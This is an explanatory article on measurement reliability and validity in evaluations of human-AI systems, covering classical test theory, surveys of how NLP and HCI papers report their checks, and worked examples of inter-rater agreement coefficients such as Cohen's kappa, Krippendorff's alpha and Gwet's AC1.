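# Reliability and Validity Checks in Evaluations of Human-AI Systems

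## What is measured when people evaluate an AI system

Evaluations of AI systems that involve people usually produce numbers, such as an average rating for a chatbot's answers, a trust score, or a count of accepted suggestions. All of these numbers contain error. Two people can rate the same answer differently, and the same person may answer a question about trust differently on different days. Reliability checks estimate how large these errors are. Validity checks examine whether the numbers measure what they are meant to measure, for example whether a trust score reflects how much people trust the system.

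Psychologists and educational testers developed most of these checks over the past century for exams and questionnaires. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), who build and test language software, and in human-computer interaction (HCI), who study how people use computers, have since applied them to human-AI systems. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 39 such systems, uses that term for an AI model together with the interface through which people use it.

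### Ratings, self-reports and behaviour

Suppose a team builds a writing assistant that proposes sentences while the user types. Three raters read a batch of its outputs and score each one from 1 to 5 for quality. Forty users write with the assistant for an hour, while the software logs which suggestions each user accepts. They then fill in a trust questionnaire, marking how far they agree with ten statements such as "I can depend on its suggestions".

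The team now has three kinds of data, and each describes something different. The ratings describe outputs. The raters are the measuring instrument, and the team hopes that differences between scores reflect differences between texts. The questionnaire answers are self-reports that describe users, and the ten items are the instrument. The logs record behaviour. A computer counts clicks with almost no error, but it is easy to infer too much from a click. A user may accept a suggestion because it is good, because the deadline is near, or because deleting half of it is quicker than typing from scratch.

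Some studies rely only on self-reports, which are easy to collect. Of the 25 papers in the SPHERE review that took quantitative measurements of a system in use, eight reported only users' ratings on Likert scales, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ma and colleagues warn that such ratings can be affected by cognitive bias and recommend adding other measurements, such as interaction logs.

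### Observed score, true score and error

The standard account of measurement error is classical test theory, which Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, trace back to work by Charles Spearman in 1904. It starts from one equation:

observed score = true score + error

The observed score is the number in the spreadsheet. The "true score" is the average the team would get if it could repeat the measurement endlessly under equivalent conditions, which, despite the name, is not the same as the truth. For rated texts, *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) uses the same equation and treats the true score as the expected score over a whole population of raters. So the true quality score of one of the assistant's sentences is the average score all eligible raters would give it, including the effect of any tastes they share.

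*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that nearly all widely used static benchmarks implicitly depend on this measurement model, since researchers treat the average score over a set of questions as the AI system's capability plus some noise.

Two assumptions do the work. Errors average out to zero, and they have no correlation with true scores. It follows that the variances (the usual measure of how far scores spread around their mean) simply add up:

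variance of observed scores = variance of true scores + variance of errors

Reliability is the true-score share of the total:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

Suppose the forty users' trust scores have a true variance of 0.6 and an error variance of 0.4. The observed variance is then 1.0 and the reliability is 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6, so 60 percent of the variance reflects real differences between users and the rest is noise. The typical error in one user's score is the square root of 0.4, about 0.63 points, which is large compared with the standard deviation of 1 point between users. If two users score half a point apart and the scores follow a normal distribution, there is roughly a one in three chance that their true scores are in the opposite order.

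Because reliability is a ratio, it depends on who or what the team measures. Suppose forty colleagues who all trust the assistant about equally fill in the same questionnaire, so the true variance drops to 0.2 while the error variance stays at 0.4. Reliability then falls to 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33, even though the questionnaire is no worse. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a similar effect with a scorer that erred on a constant 4.72% of its verdicts. A standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the scored answers differed from one another.

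Reliability is therefore a property of a set of scores, not of the AI system. An assistant that crashes every hour is unreliable in the everyday sense, but counts of its crashes may still be highly reliable data.

### Where the error comes from

The model combines all error into one term, but error has several sources, and each common check detects only some of them. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) lists consistency across occasions, test editions and raters. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar list for language software and adds consistency across items. Four sources of error matter most for the writing assistant.

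| Source of error | How it arises in the example | Check that detects it | What stays fixed during the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | The three raters understand "quality" differently | Inter-rater agreement: how far different raters give the same outputs the same scores | The outputs and the rating instructions |
| Item | Some users read one trust statement in an unusual way | Internal consistency: how strongly the items vary together (split-half reliability is one version) | The users and the day |
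| Occasion | A user answers after a bad morning, or a rater is tired | Test-retest reliability for users; intra-rater agreement for a rater who scores the same outputs again | The items, and the users or raters |
| Sample of participants | These forty users happen to be more trusting than most | Repetition of the whole study with new participants | The questionnaire and the procedure |

The right-hand column shows why a good result on one check is no evidence about the others. If a condition stays the same throughout a check, the error it causes cannot show up as inconsistency.

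For example, suppose the trust questionnaire's error variance of 0.4 consists of 0.25 from the day (mood, tiredness, an awkward writing task) and 0.15 from users' odd readings of particular items. A bad mood lowers all ten answers together, so they remain consistent with one another, and internal consistency is (0.6 + 0.25) / 1.0 = 0.85. If the team gives the same questionnaire a week later, the moods have changed but the odd readings recur, so the correlation between the two weeks is (0.6 + 0.15) / 1.0 = 0.75. Either figure would look respectable in a paper, but the reliability is still 0.6 for conclusions meant to hold beyond one day and one set of wordings.

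This kind of overstatement also occurs in real data. *A novel way to quantify schizophrenia symptoms in clinical trials* cites a finding by Vispoel and colleagues that reliability coefficients can be as much as 24% too high, because a coefficient from a single occasion does not account for temporary states such as fatigue, and a test-retest coefficient does not account for reactions to specific items.

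The right figure depends on the question. Lee and Harris insist that no definition of a repetition is universally correct, and that researchers have to choose one that suits how they will use the scores. If the team only wants to know how far users trusted the assistant that afternoon, the effects of the afternoon are part of the true score and 0.85 is the right number. But that number is misleading in a paper that goes on to discuss trust as a lasting attitude.

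The gap between checks can be much wider than in this invented case. In a study of medical students, *Validity, reliability and feasibility of a new observation rating tool*, an eleven-item rating form had an internal consistency of 0.87, but agreement between raters was only 0.32 for a single rating. Perhaps each rater marked all eleven items according to an overall impression of the student, and those impressions differed between raters. The investigators estimated that it would take six raters per student to raise a combined coefficient above 0.7. In *The development and validation of an instrument*, which is closer to the judging of AI outputs, raters scored media reports about health research. Internal consistency was again 0.87, but reliability between two raters was 0.68 and the overall coefficient for the scale was 0.54, so a reader who saw only the internal consistency would greatly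 overestimate the quality of the scores.

Zhu's experiment shows that internal consistency can also fail to reveal a scorer's errors in an AI evaluation. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked short science answers against ten-point checklists, and Zhu knew the correct verdict on every point. The model was too lenient, crediting 10.4% of the points that were absent. Yet the internal consistency coefficient was 0.5223 for its verdicts, compared with 0.5231 for the error-free verdicts. Zhu acknowledges that the match was this close partly by luck, because errors scattered at random would have lowered the figure to about 0.47. Regardless of luck, the coefficient could not isolate the scorer's errors, because one model under one prompt did all the scoring and the data therefore contained no variation between scorers.

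Unlike measurement error, error from the sample of participants shifts the group average without changing any individual's score. With forty users and an observed variance of 1.0, the standard error of the average trust score is the square root of 1.0 / 40, or 0.16 points. A questionnaire with no measurement error would reduce it only to the square root of 0.6 / 40, or 0.12 points. Most of the uncertainty about the average comes from which forty people took part, and improving the questionnaire items would not remove it.

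### Consistent scores for the wrong thing

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of what the evaluators intended to measure. Their target is usually a construct, which is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as trust, helpfulness or workload.

Suppose three raters all treat length as a sign of quality, giving the assistant's long sentences a 5 and its short ones a 2. They agree with one another almost perfectly, and each gives the same scores a month later. The scores are reliable, but they measure length rather than quality. Adding more raters with the same habit would not help, because the true score is the average over such raters and so includes their preference for length.

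The example is plausible. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists superficial fluency and verbosity among the ways AI can raise scores without improving the ability under study. It also warns of the opposite fault, an outcome that covers only the part of a task that the AI makes easier. Typing speed would be such an outcome if the team wanted to know whether people write better with the assistant.

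*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies a common shorthand to AI evaluation, in which random error is a problem of reliability and systematic error a problem of validity. The shorthand is useful but a little too simple, because systematic error can also lower reliability. If only one of the three raters favours long sentences, that rater's bias is systematic but still lowers inter-rater agreement. Inter-rater agreement fails to reveal the bias only when all three share it.

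Poor validity and poor reliability also call for different repairs. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that a measure with poor validity may work well for some other purpose. The raters' scores, for example, could serve as a decent index of length. They add that poor reliability may require only a better way to measure the same idea. A noisy trust questionnaire may need clearer items but no change to the team's notion of trust.

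### Valid measures and valid experiments

Researchers use the word "validity" for experiments as well, and there it covers more ground. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, distinguish four types:

- Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the treatment and the outcome vary together at all, and how strongly.
- Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the difference.
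- Construct validity concerns whether the people, settings, treatments and measures in the study represent the general concepts that researchers use to describe them.
- External validity concerns whether the causal effect would hold for other people, settings, treatments and measures.

The validity of a measure falls under construct validity, whereas random assignment mainly serves internal validity. If the team wants to know whether explanations beside each suggestion raise trust, it can randomly choose twenty users to see them. Any initial differences between the two groups are then due to chance, and more trusting users cannot choose their own group. Counterbalancing has a similar purpose when every user tries both versions. Half begin with one and half with the other, so that practice and fatigue do not favour either.

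Neither precaution affects whether the ten items measure trust. If the items instead measure how pleasant the assistant is, a flawless experiment will show that explanations make it more pleasant, but the paper will report a rise in trust. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls such a result "a credible answer to the wrong question". Conversely, an excellent trust questionnaire cannot fix a comparison in which users chose their own version.

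Random assignment does not guarantee a valid causal conclusion. Shadish, Cook and Campbell treat validity as a property of inferences, not of designs, because a randomised experiment can still go wrong, for instance when more people drop out of one group than the other. In AI studies, participants in the control group may also use a chatbot without telling the researchers, or the company behind the model may update it during the study.

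Papers on human-AI systems often group checks on the study design and checks on the measure under one heading. In their review, Ma and colleagues found randomised designs, counterbalancing and previously validated questionnaires listed under "validity". Only the questionnaires concern the measure. The review's sample entry has the same gap. It covers a study in which twelve professional journalists compared AngleKindling, a tool that proposes story angles, with a rival tool and rated, among other things, how helpful it was. The only validation the entry lists is counterbalancing the order in which the journalists used the tools. This makes the comparison fairer but is not evidence that the ratings measured helpfulness.

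## Which checks published studies report and which they omit

Ma and colleagues coded all 39 papers in their review on the same points as the AngleKindling study, including whether the researchers had checked their own measurements. The papers appeared between January 2022 and September 2024, 21 at CHI, the leading HCI conference, and 18 at NLP conferences. Each presents a system built on a large language model and some evaluation of it.

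Nearly every reliability check in the papers measured inter-rater agreement. For example, NarrativePlay, which describes a system for interactive stories, reported Fleiss' kappa, an agreement coefficient for more than two raters. Only one paper reported Cronbach's alpha, the usual coefficient of internal consistency, and none used split-half or test-retest reliability. Ma and colleagues recommend that teams who write their own questionnaires also use factor analysis, a way to infer from the correlations between items how many distinct things a questionnaire measures.

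The evaluations were also small and mostly short. Only five of the 39 papers had more than 30 participants. Two teams studied their systems in real use. One had people use an application called ContextCam in daily life for three days, and the other opened a dialogue system to the public for over six months.

None of the 39 papers included a test-retest check, which shows that such checks are rare but not how rare. If 7.4 percent of all such papers included one, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 39 would be 5 percent, so a true share of a few percent is compatible with the result. The sample was also not random. Ma and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "user", "system" and "LLM", and they acknowledge leaving out medical journals, education conferences and other places where habits may differ.

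There is also little evidence that the coding was reliable. Six members of the team independently coded the same two papers and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements and divided up the other 37 papers. A coder who overlooked one sentence in an appendix could therefore have left the count for Cronbach's alpha at one paper when it should be two, but coders would have had to miss many such sentences for the check to be common. The coding guide may also have confused some coders by giving inter-rater reliability as an example of internal consistency, although the two checks detect different errors.

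A bigger problem is that the share of papers reporting Cronbach's alpha, one in 39, counts any papers for which the coefficient was unsuitable. Alpha needs at least two items about the same construct. It would make sense for AXNav, a tool that replays accessibility tests, because its developers asked users three rating questions about usefulness. Ma and colleagues do not say how many of the 39 papers used groups of questions like this, so the share of suitable papers that omitted alpha is unknown.

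### Ratings of generated text

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger survey that covers only human ratings of AI outputs. It started from 9,172 papers published between 2023 and 2025 at ACL, the main NLP conference, and its sister conferences. The team used keyword searches and language models to narrow these to 1,891 papers in which people evaluate longer AI-generated texts, such as summaries or dialogue. They then drew a sample from the 2024 and 2025 papers, read 284 in full, and scored each on 20 criteria for what a reader needs to interpret or repeat the evaluation.

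The team expected most studies to report about 15 or 16 of the 20. More than half reported seven or fewer, and only five papers reported more than 13. These are the criteria that bear most on measurement error:

| What the authors reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| The number of outputs rated | 85% |
| The number of raters | 77% |
| The instructions to raters | 52% |
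| A figure for inter-rater agreement | 46% |
| How they resolved disagreements | about 30% |
| Steps to ensure good ratings, such as training | 22% |
| The number of outputs behind the agreement figure | 17% |
| A standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9% |
| A power analysis (a calculation of the sample size needed to detect an effect) | 0% |

Agreement between raters was the most common reliability check. It can usually be calculated when a study has more than one rater, but only 51 percent of the papers that reported having more than one gave an agreement figure. The typical study was small, with a median of three raters and 170 outputs, although the number of outputs ranged from 10 to 23,040. Few papers reported how many outputs their agreement figure was based on, so readers often cannot tell whether a coefficient of, say, 0.6 is a precise estimate or could easily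 have been 0.4.

Mei and colleagues checked their own coding by comparing three coders' answers on five papers with the answers the two lead authors had agreed on. The coders matched those answers on 81 percent of yes/no questions, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.51. They matched on 69 percent of multiple-choice questions with one answer (kappa 0.52) and 53 percent of those that allowed several (kappa 0.46). A later passage, which the team offers as a model for other researchers, gives different figures for the same exercise: 73 percent and a kappa of 0.54 for yes/no questions, and kappas of 0.25 to 0.3 for the rest. On either set of figures, the coders disagreed with the lead authors fairly often. After training, each coder worked alone on a separate batch, and a lead author spot-checked 105 papers.

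Coding errors on this scale could move a figure such as 46 percent by several points, on top of a sampling error of about three points. But they could hardly explain the gap between the 85 percent of papers that reported the number of outputs and the 9 percent that reported any measure of statistical uncertainty.

None of the survey's 37 coding questions concerns internal consistency or whether a rater judged the same output twice. The evidence that studies report inter-rater agreement instead of other checks therefore comes mainly from the 39 papers that Ma and colleagues reviewed, with some support from Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that NLP papers rarely report intra-rater agreement.

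Reporting does not seem to be improving, although researchers are writing more about the problem. Mei and colleagues used a language model to code the larger set of 1,891 papers and found similar rates from 2023 to 2025. For 78 percent of papers, the model agreed with human coders about whether an agreement figure was present, so it could have missed a modest change. Complaints about reporting go back to at least 2020, when a survey by Howcroft and colleagues described inconsistent criteria and reporting in human evaluation. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) cite that survey in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, their review of 257 papers about evaluation methods going back to 1981. They found that the share of these papers concerned with reproducibility rose from 1.7 percent in the years up to 2021 to 15 percent in 2022 to 2024.

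Better reporting matters more now that researchers also use human ratings to test LLM judges, but Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting in the papers that used ratings this way. They add that procedures also lack standardisation within particular fields, citing a 2025 review by Awasthi and colleagues of how people evaluate language models in healthcare.

### Questionnaires about AI systems

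The counts for questionnaires are older and less complete. *The State of Speech in HCI* (Clark, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 68 studies of speech interfaces, including telephone systems and voice assistants such as Siri. Forty of the studies used questionnaires, and researchers built their own in 38. Few papers used established instruments. Three used the System Usability Scale, a standard usability questionnaire, and three used the unmodified NASA Task Load Index, which measures workload. Clark and colleagues conclude that most studies relied on home-made measures without adequate tests of reliability or validity.

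A team that uses an established questionnaire can at least cite evidence from earlier users. The 38 studies used home-made questionnaires without such evidence, so they had the greatest need for checks of their own. Some asked only one question about a construct, which made it impossible to check internal consistency.

The systems in that review predate today's chatbots, and there are signs that reporting is changing. Ma and colleagues found authors citing the System Usability Scale and the NASA Task Load Index as evidence of validity, but give no count. But in *Measurement practices in user experience (UX) research*, Perrig, Aeschbach and colleagues (2024) still cited repeated complaints about the improper use of rating scales as grounds for a systematic review of the practice.

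Researchers on AI systems have discussed the reporting of these checks most often for measures of trust. In *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies that measured trust in AI by questionnaire. They classified the definitions, items, AI systems and tasks, but did not count how many studies reported reliability. Such a count would have overstated how often the wider literature reports it, because they accepted only journal articles that used more than one item, on the grounds that these were likely to meet a higher standard of measurement. This excluded conference papers and single-question measures, where one would expect the fewest checks. Even so, 13 of the 45 papers gave no clear definition of trust, which makes it hard to say what a check of their validity should test.

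*Human and AI Trust* (2025) states more bluntly that most studies with adapted trust questionnaires ran one validation test or none, though it too gives no percentage. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2024) write that researchers often have to borrow questionnaires from other fields that nobody has validated for AI. These specialists know the literature, but they were also presenting a new instrument or a validation study, so they had some reason to stress the gap. The evidence points fairly clearly to a lack of validation but doesn't establish its extent.

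### Not reported, not done and not applicable

When a paper gives no coefficient, the team may never have run the check, may have run it and left out the result, or may have done a study to which the check did not apply. Readers of the surveys mostly cannot tell these cases apart. Ma and colleagues told their coders to credit a paper with a technique only if its authors explicitly mentioned it. Mei and colleagues used a single code, "No or N/A", for both missing and inapplicable information. They also coded only the first human evaluation in each paper, so they did not count an agreement figure for a second evaluation.

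These rules make practice look worse than it is. Another rule makes it look better, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however inadequate. For example, a paper that gives a kappa without stating which outputs or which question it refers to counts as having reported agreement.

Mei and colleagues warn against treating an agreement figure as proof of quality, or a missing one as proof of a fault. If raters discuss each disagreement until they reach a common verdict, their final verdicts will always agree perfectly, so the figure is uninformative. A low coefficient is also ambiguous, because it may come from unclear instructions or from a question on which reasonable people differ.

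A consensus process is a valid reason to omit an agreement figure, but it seems to explain few of the omissions. More than half of the 284 papers gave no agreement figure, while only 14 (about 5 percent) described a consensus process. The true number may be higher, because 202 papers did not explain how they dealt with disagreement, and some of those teams may have talked their differences through without reporting it.

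Some teams may also omit agreement coefficients because they are low. A team that obtains a kappa of 0.2 has an obvious motive to leave it out, especially when half the field reports no coefficient and reviewers do not insist on one. If this happens often, published coefficients are higher than typical ones. The surveys contain no direct evidence for or against this, since that would require the unpublished ratings.

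When a study does not report a check, readers do not know the size of the error and so cannot tell how far to trust the result, whether or not the check was done. One added sentence can fix the omission if the check was done, but running it for the first time may require different data.

### Why teams leave checks out

The two surveys looked at papers and did not ask authors for their reasons, so explanations have to come from what each check demands.

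| Check | Extra data needed | Where it does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater agreement | None, if several raters scored the same outputs | One rater, or scores settled by discussion |
| Cronbach's alpha, split-half reliability | None | One question per construct |
| Intra-rater agreement | A second round of scoring by the same raters | Scores that a computer logs |
| Test-retest reliability | A second session with the same users | Feelings or opinions that should change between sessions |

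The difficulty of running a second session is a good explanation for the absence of test-retest checks. In the AngleKindling study, twelve journalists each received $30 for a session of up to an hour. Paying them for a second session would have added only $360, but it would have been hard to get twelve working journalists to come back. Some would have dropped out, perhaps the ones who liked the tool least. If they had used the tool between sessions, a changed score might reflect what they had learned about it rather than an error in the measure.

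Researchers can retest participants months later. Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues (2023), in *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire*, developed an 18-item questionnaire about how people see a speech interface as a conversation partner. For one of their studies, they recruited 254 people and asked them to answer again after 12 and 16 weeks. But the whole purpose of that project was to build a questionnaire. It makes more sense for specialists to do this work once, and for later users to cite the result, than for every team with a new writing assistant to repeat it. A cited reliability coefficient is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because one from a varied online sample may be too high for twelve journalists who all feel much the same about a tool.

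Ma and colleagues found Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, only once, and the effort of computing it does not explain why it is so rare. Anyone who has the answers to a ten-item questionnaire can compute it in a minute, with no new participants. If convenience determined which checks studies report, alpha should be about as common as inter-rater agreement in studies that use questionnaires.

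One possible reason studies omit internal consistency checks is that many teams ask only one question about each construct, such as trust, enjoyment or effort. The check does not apply to single questions, so its absence is not a reporting oversight, but it does point to a weakness in the design. A user can misread a single question as easily as one of ten, and researchers then have no related answers that might reveal the mistake. Short questionnaires do have an advantage, because users tire of long ones and their later answers may be unreliable.

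Habit is the other likely reason. NLP researchers routinely report agreement between the people who label their data, and they may do the same in evaluations without asking which other errors matter. This would fit the pattern in the 39 papers, but the same pattern could appear if single questions were common. Nobody has published a count of multi-item questionnaires, which could show which explanation is right.

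Extra work is a weaker reason for omitting intra-rater agreement than for omitting any other check, because the raters are already trained and the outputs are already available. In the median design of three raters and 170 outputs, asking each rater to score 30 outputs again adds less than a fifth to the work. Raters who remember their first scores will tend to repeat them, but waiting before rescoring and changing the order of the outputs reduce this problem.

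Small samples are a better reason for omitting test-retest reliability. Suppose twelve users answer a trust questionnaire twice and their scores correlate at 0.80. The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.94, so the measure could be poor or excellent. With 30 users, the interval still runs from 0.62 to 0.90. Only five of the 39 papers in Ma and colleagues' review had more than 30 participants, so most of those teams could not have estimated test-retest reliability precisely. A team might reasonably decide that such an imprecise estimate does not justify a second session. But a small sample does not reduce measurement error, and both make a comparison between two versions of the system less precise.

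Finally, Mei and colleagues accept that details take up space and that teams working on fast-changing models may put speed first, but argue that one paragraph can hold the essentials. They include one about their own study as an example. Their argument is convincing for reporting, but less so for checks that require another round of data.

### Forms, checklists and their effect

If authors omit information partly out of habit, a form that prompts them for it might help. In NLP, Shimorina and Belz published the Human Evaluation Datasheet in 2022 as a template for recording the details of experiments with human evaluators, and Belz and Thomson released version 3.0 in 2025. Conferences also have their own checklists, which authors complete when they submit a paper.

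The conference checklists barely cover measurement error. Dhar and colleagues compared the checklists of ACL and NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, with 22 long-standing concerns about evaluation. The ACL checklist addresses eight of them in some form and the NeurIPS checklist six. For human evaluation, both have items on the instructions participants received and details of their pay, but neither has one on construct validity. An author could therefore answer every question about human participants in full without considering whether the ratings are reliable.

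Papers often omit even the items on the checklist. Mei and colleagues found rater instructions in only 52 percent of papers from ACL and its sister conferences, and information about pay in 29 percent. These figures may understate compliance with the checklist, because authors may have given the details only on the form, and pay is irrelevant when authors rate the outputs themselves. Still, asking for these details on a form does not seem to be enough. Mei and colleagues blame a lack of enforcement, since authors fill in the forms themselves and reviewers rarely check whether the answers are accurate or complete.

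SPHERE, the review by Ma and colleagues, is named after a form of this kind, an evaluation card. The card has five questions: what a team evaluates, how, with whom, over what period, and how it has validated the evaluation. The last question requires separate entries for reliability and validity, which the conference checklists do not. A drawback of the card is its breadth. Reliability gets only one line, and a team can fill it with a single kappa even if the main result depends on a questionnaire that the kappa does not cover.

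Ma and colleagues tried the card in two small case studies. In the first, two researchers whose papers were in the review considered how they would improve their own evaluations, both before and after filling in a card. After filling it in, both talked about adding a long-term study in real use, and one also mentioned statistical tests for repeated evaluations of the model. In the second, two doctoral students wrote plans for reproducing a study from the other's field, first from the paper alone and then with the card as well. One of them had planned only the user study at first, but added the automated evaluation and the case study after seeing the card.

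The participants found the card useful, and their revised plans were more detailed and accurate. But only four people took part, and all of them saw the card on their second attempt, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the task twice. A comparison group that revised its plans without the card would have separated the two effects. Neither case study measured whether people who use the card run more reliability checks, which is the result that matters most here.

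Ma and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may fill in the card just for show. They cite Heger and colleagues (2022), who interviewed machine learning practitioners who had to document their datasets on a similar form. Many saw the paperwork as time taken from more important tasks, and some entered as little as they could.

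## Inter-rater agreement and how its coefficients work

Agreement between raters is often the only reliability figure a paper reports, but that figure depends heavily on which coefficient the team chose. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a comparison by ten Hove and colleagues in which 20 coefficients gave significantly different results on the same data. Most coefficients for labels take the share of outputs on which raters agree and subtract an amount for chance agreement, and they differ mainly in how large that amount is.

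Suppose two raters label 100 answers from a chatbot as safe or harmful:

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Rater A: safe | 5 | 45 | 50 |

The two raters gave the same label to 90 of the 100 answers, so percent agreement is 90 percent. This measure doesn't account for agreement by chance. Two people choosing at random between two equally likely labels would agree on about 50 of the answers, and with three labels they would agree on about 33. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, conclude that percent agreement alone cannot be compared across studies, because it depends on the number of labels and how often raters use each one.

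### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, published in 1960, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two raters achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

*Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) quotes Cohen's description of kappa as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration". Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each used every label as often as they actually did but ignored what the answers say. If two raters agree on 90% of the answers and each calls half of them harmful, then by chance they would both say "harmful" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the answers and both say "safe" for another 0.25. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Kappa is negative when raters agree less often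 than chance would predict.

Other coefficients use the same formula but estimate chance agreement differently. Bennett's S assumes that all labels are equally likely, while Scott's pi assumes that both raters use the labels in the same proportions, which it estimates by pooling their labels. When the labels are fairly balanced, the choice of coefficient makes little difference. In Artstein and Poesio's example, two raters agree on 70 of 100 utterances, which gives 0.40 for S, 0.341 for Scott's pi and 0.348 for Cohen's kappa.

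### More raters, ordered scales and missing ratings

Cohen's kappa handles only two raters. Fleiss' kappa handles more by looking at pairs. If three raters judge an answer and two of them call it harmful, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement on that answer is 1/3. In general, with n raters, of whom n_j choose label j, it is

agreement on one output = sum of n_j(n_j − 1) over all labels / n(n − 1)

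Fleiss' kappa averages the proportion of agreeing rater pairs over all outputs and corrects for chance with the same formula as Cohen's kappa. To calculate expected agreement, it pools the labels from all raters and sums the squared proportion of each label. Despite its name, it therefore extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. It requires the same number of ratings for every output.

On a scale from 1 to 5, scores of 4 and 5 are closer than scores of 1 and 5, but the coefficients so far count both pairs simply as disagreements. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps more weight:

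weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement / weighted expected disagreement)

The weight can be the distance between the two scores (linear) or its square (quadratic). *PrivDev* (2026) uses quadratic weights, expressed as credit for near agreement: 1 − (distance / range of the scale)². On a 1-to-5 scale, a 4 against a 5 earns 0.94 of full credit, compared with 0.75 under linear weights, and a 1 against a 5 earns nothing under either.

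Weighted kappa can overstate agreement. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored how easily people could access and deploy AI models that analyse geographic data. All their disagreements were between levels 2 and 3, and the quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.912, higher than the unweighted kappa. The weighted figure is reasonable if adjacent levels mean much the same. But if level 3 were the pass mark, each disagreement would be about whether a model passed.

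Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

Krippendorff's alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between ratings of the same output. Expected disagreement is the average difference between two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings in the study. The difference between two labels is 0 if they match and 1 if they do not. For numbers, it is usually the squared distance, and ranks have their own formula. In the example, there are 100 "harmful" and 100 "safe" ratings, so expected disagreement is 2 × 100 × 100 / (200 × 199) = 0.503. Observed disagreement is 0.10, so Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.503 = 0.80.

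Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed Krippendorff's alpha as the standard measure because it works with any number of raters, different kinds of scale and missing ratings. Missing ratings are common in AI evaluations, where crowdworkers often each rate only some of the outputs. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, Krippendorff explains that alpha is 0 when raters either cannot tell the units apart or assign values at random. The first case has long been disputed.

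### When harmful answers are rare

Now suppose that the chatbot seldom produces anything harmful. The raters again agree on 90 of 100 answers:

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Rater A: safe | 5 | 88 | 93 |

Two raters who each said "safe" 93 percent of the time without reading anything would agree on 87 percent of the answers (0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87). The real raters' agreement exceeded this by only 3 of a possible 13 percentage points, so kappa is 0.23. Krippendorff's alpha also falls, to 0.24. But AC1, a coefficient Kilem Gwet introduced in the early 2000s, rises to 0.89.

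| Measure | Half the labels "harmful" | 7 percent "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on "harmful" | 90% | 29% |
| Agreement on "safe" | 90% | 95% |

The last two rows show, for each label, the share of its uses that the other rater matched. In the second sample, the raters used "harmful" 14 times in total, but only two answers received it from both raters, so four of the 14 uses had a match.

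AC1 has the same form as kappa but, for two labels, sets the expected agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of "harmful" labels. Here that is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.13, compared with 0.87 for kappa. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) explains that Gwet assumes raters are certain about some outputs and guess at random on the rest. Nobody can observe how often they guess, so Gwet estimates it from the balance of the labels, because an even split may be a sign of guessing. This is the weakest step in the reasoning, since careful raters will also produce an even split if the test set was deliberately built with equal numbers of harmful and safe answers.

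*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) also summarises Gwet's objection that kappa's chance term treats every rating as random, although most raters are clearly not guessing most of the time. It also cites a reply by Kraemer and colleagues, who point out that high reliability is hard to achieve for any measure when the things being measured are nearly all alike. A sample of almost entirely safe answers has this problem, as did the forty colleagues who all trusted the writing assistant about equally.

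Vach and Gerke firmly oppose using AC1 as a replacement for kappa. They show that AC1's chance term is the probability that two independent raters *disagree*, and that, for the same percent agreement, AC1 rises as one label becomes more common. In one of their examples, two raters each call 90 percent of cases positive and agree on 80 percent of cases, the minimum those proportions allow. AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

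The chatbot sample gives a similar result. If rater B had marked all 100 answers "safe" without reading them, percent agreement with rater A would be 93 percent and AC1 would be 0.92, higher than for the two raters who read the answers. Kappa would be 0. Percent agreement and AC1 are therefore poor safeguards in a safety evaluation, because they can be higher when a rater ignores the task.

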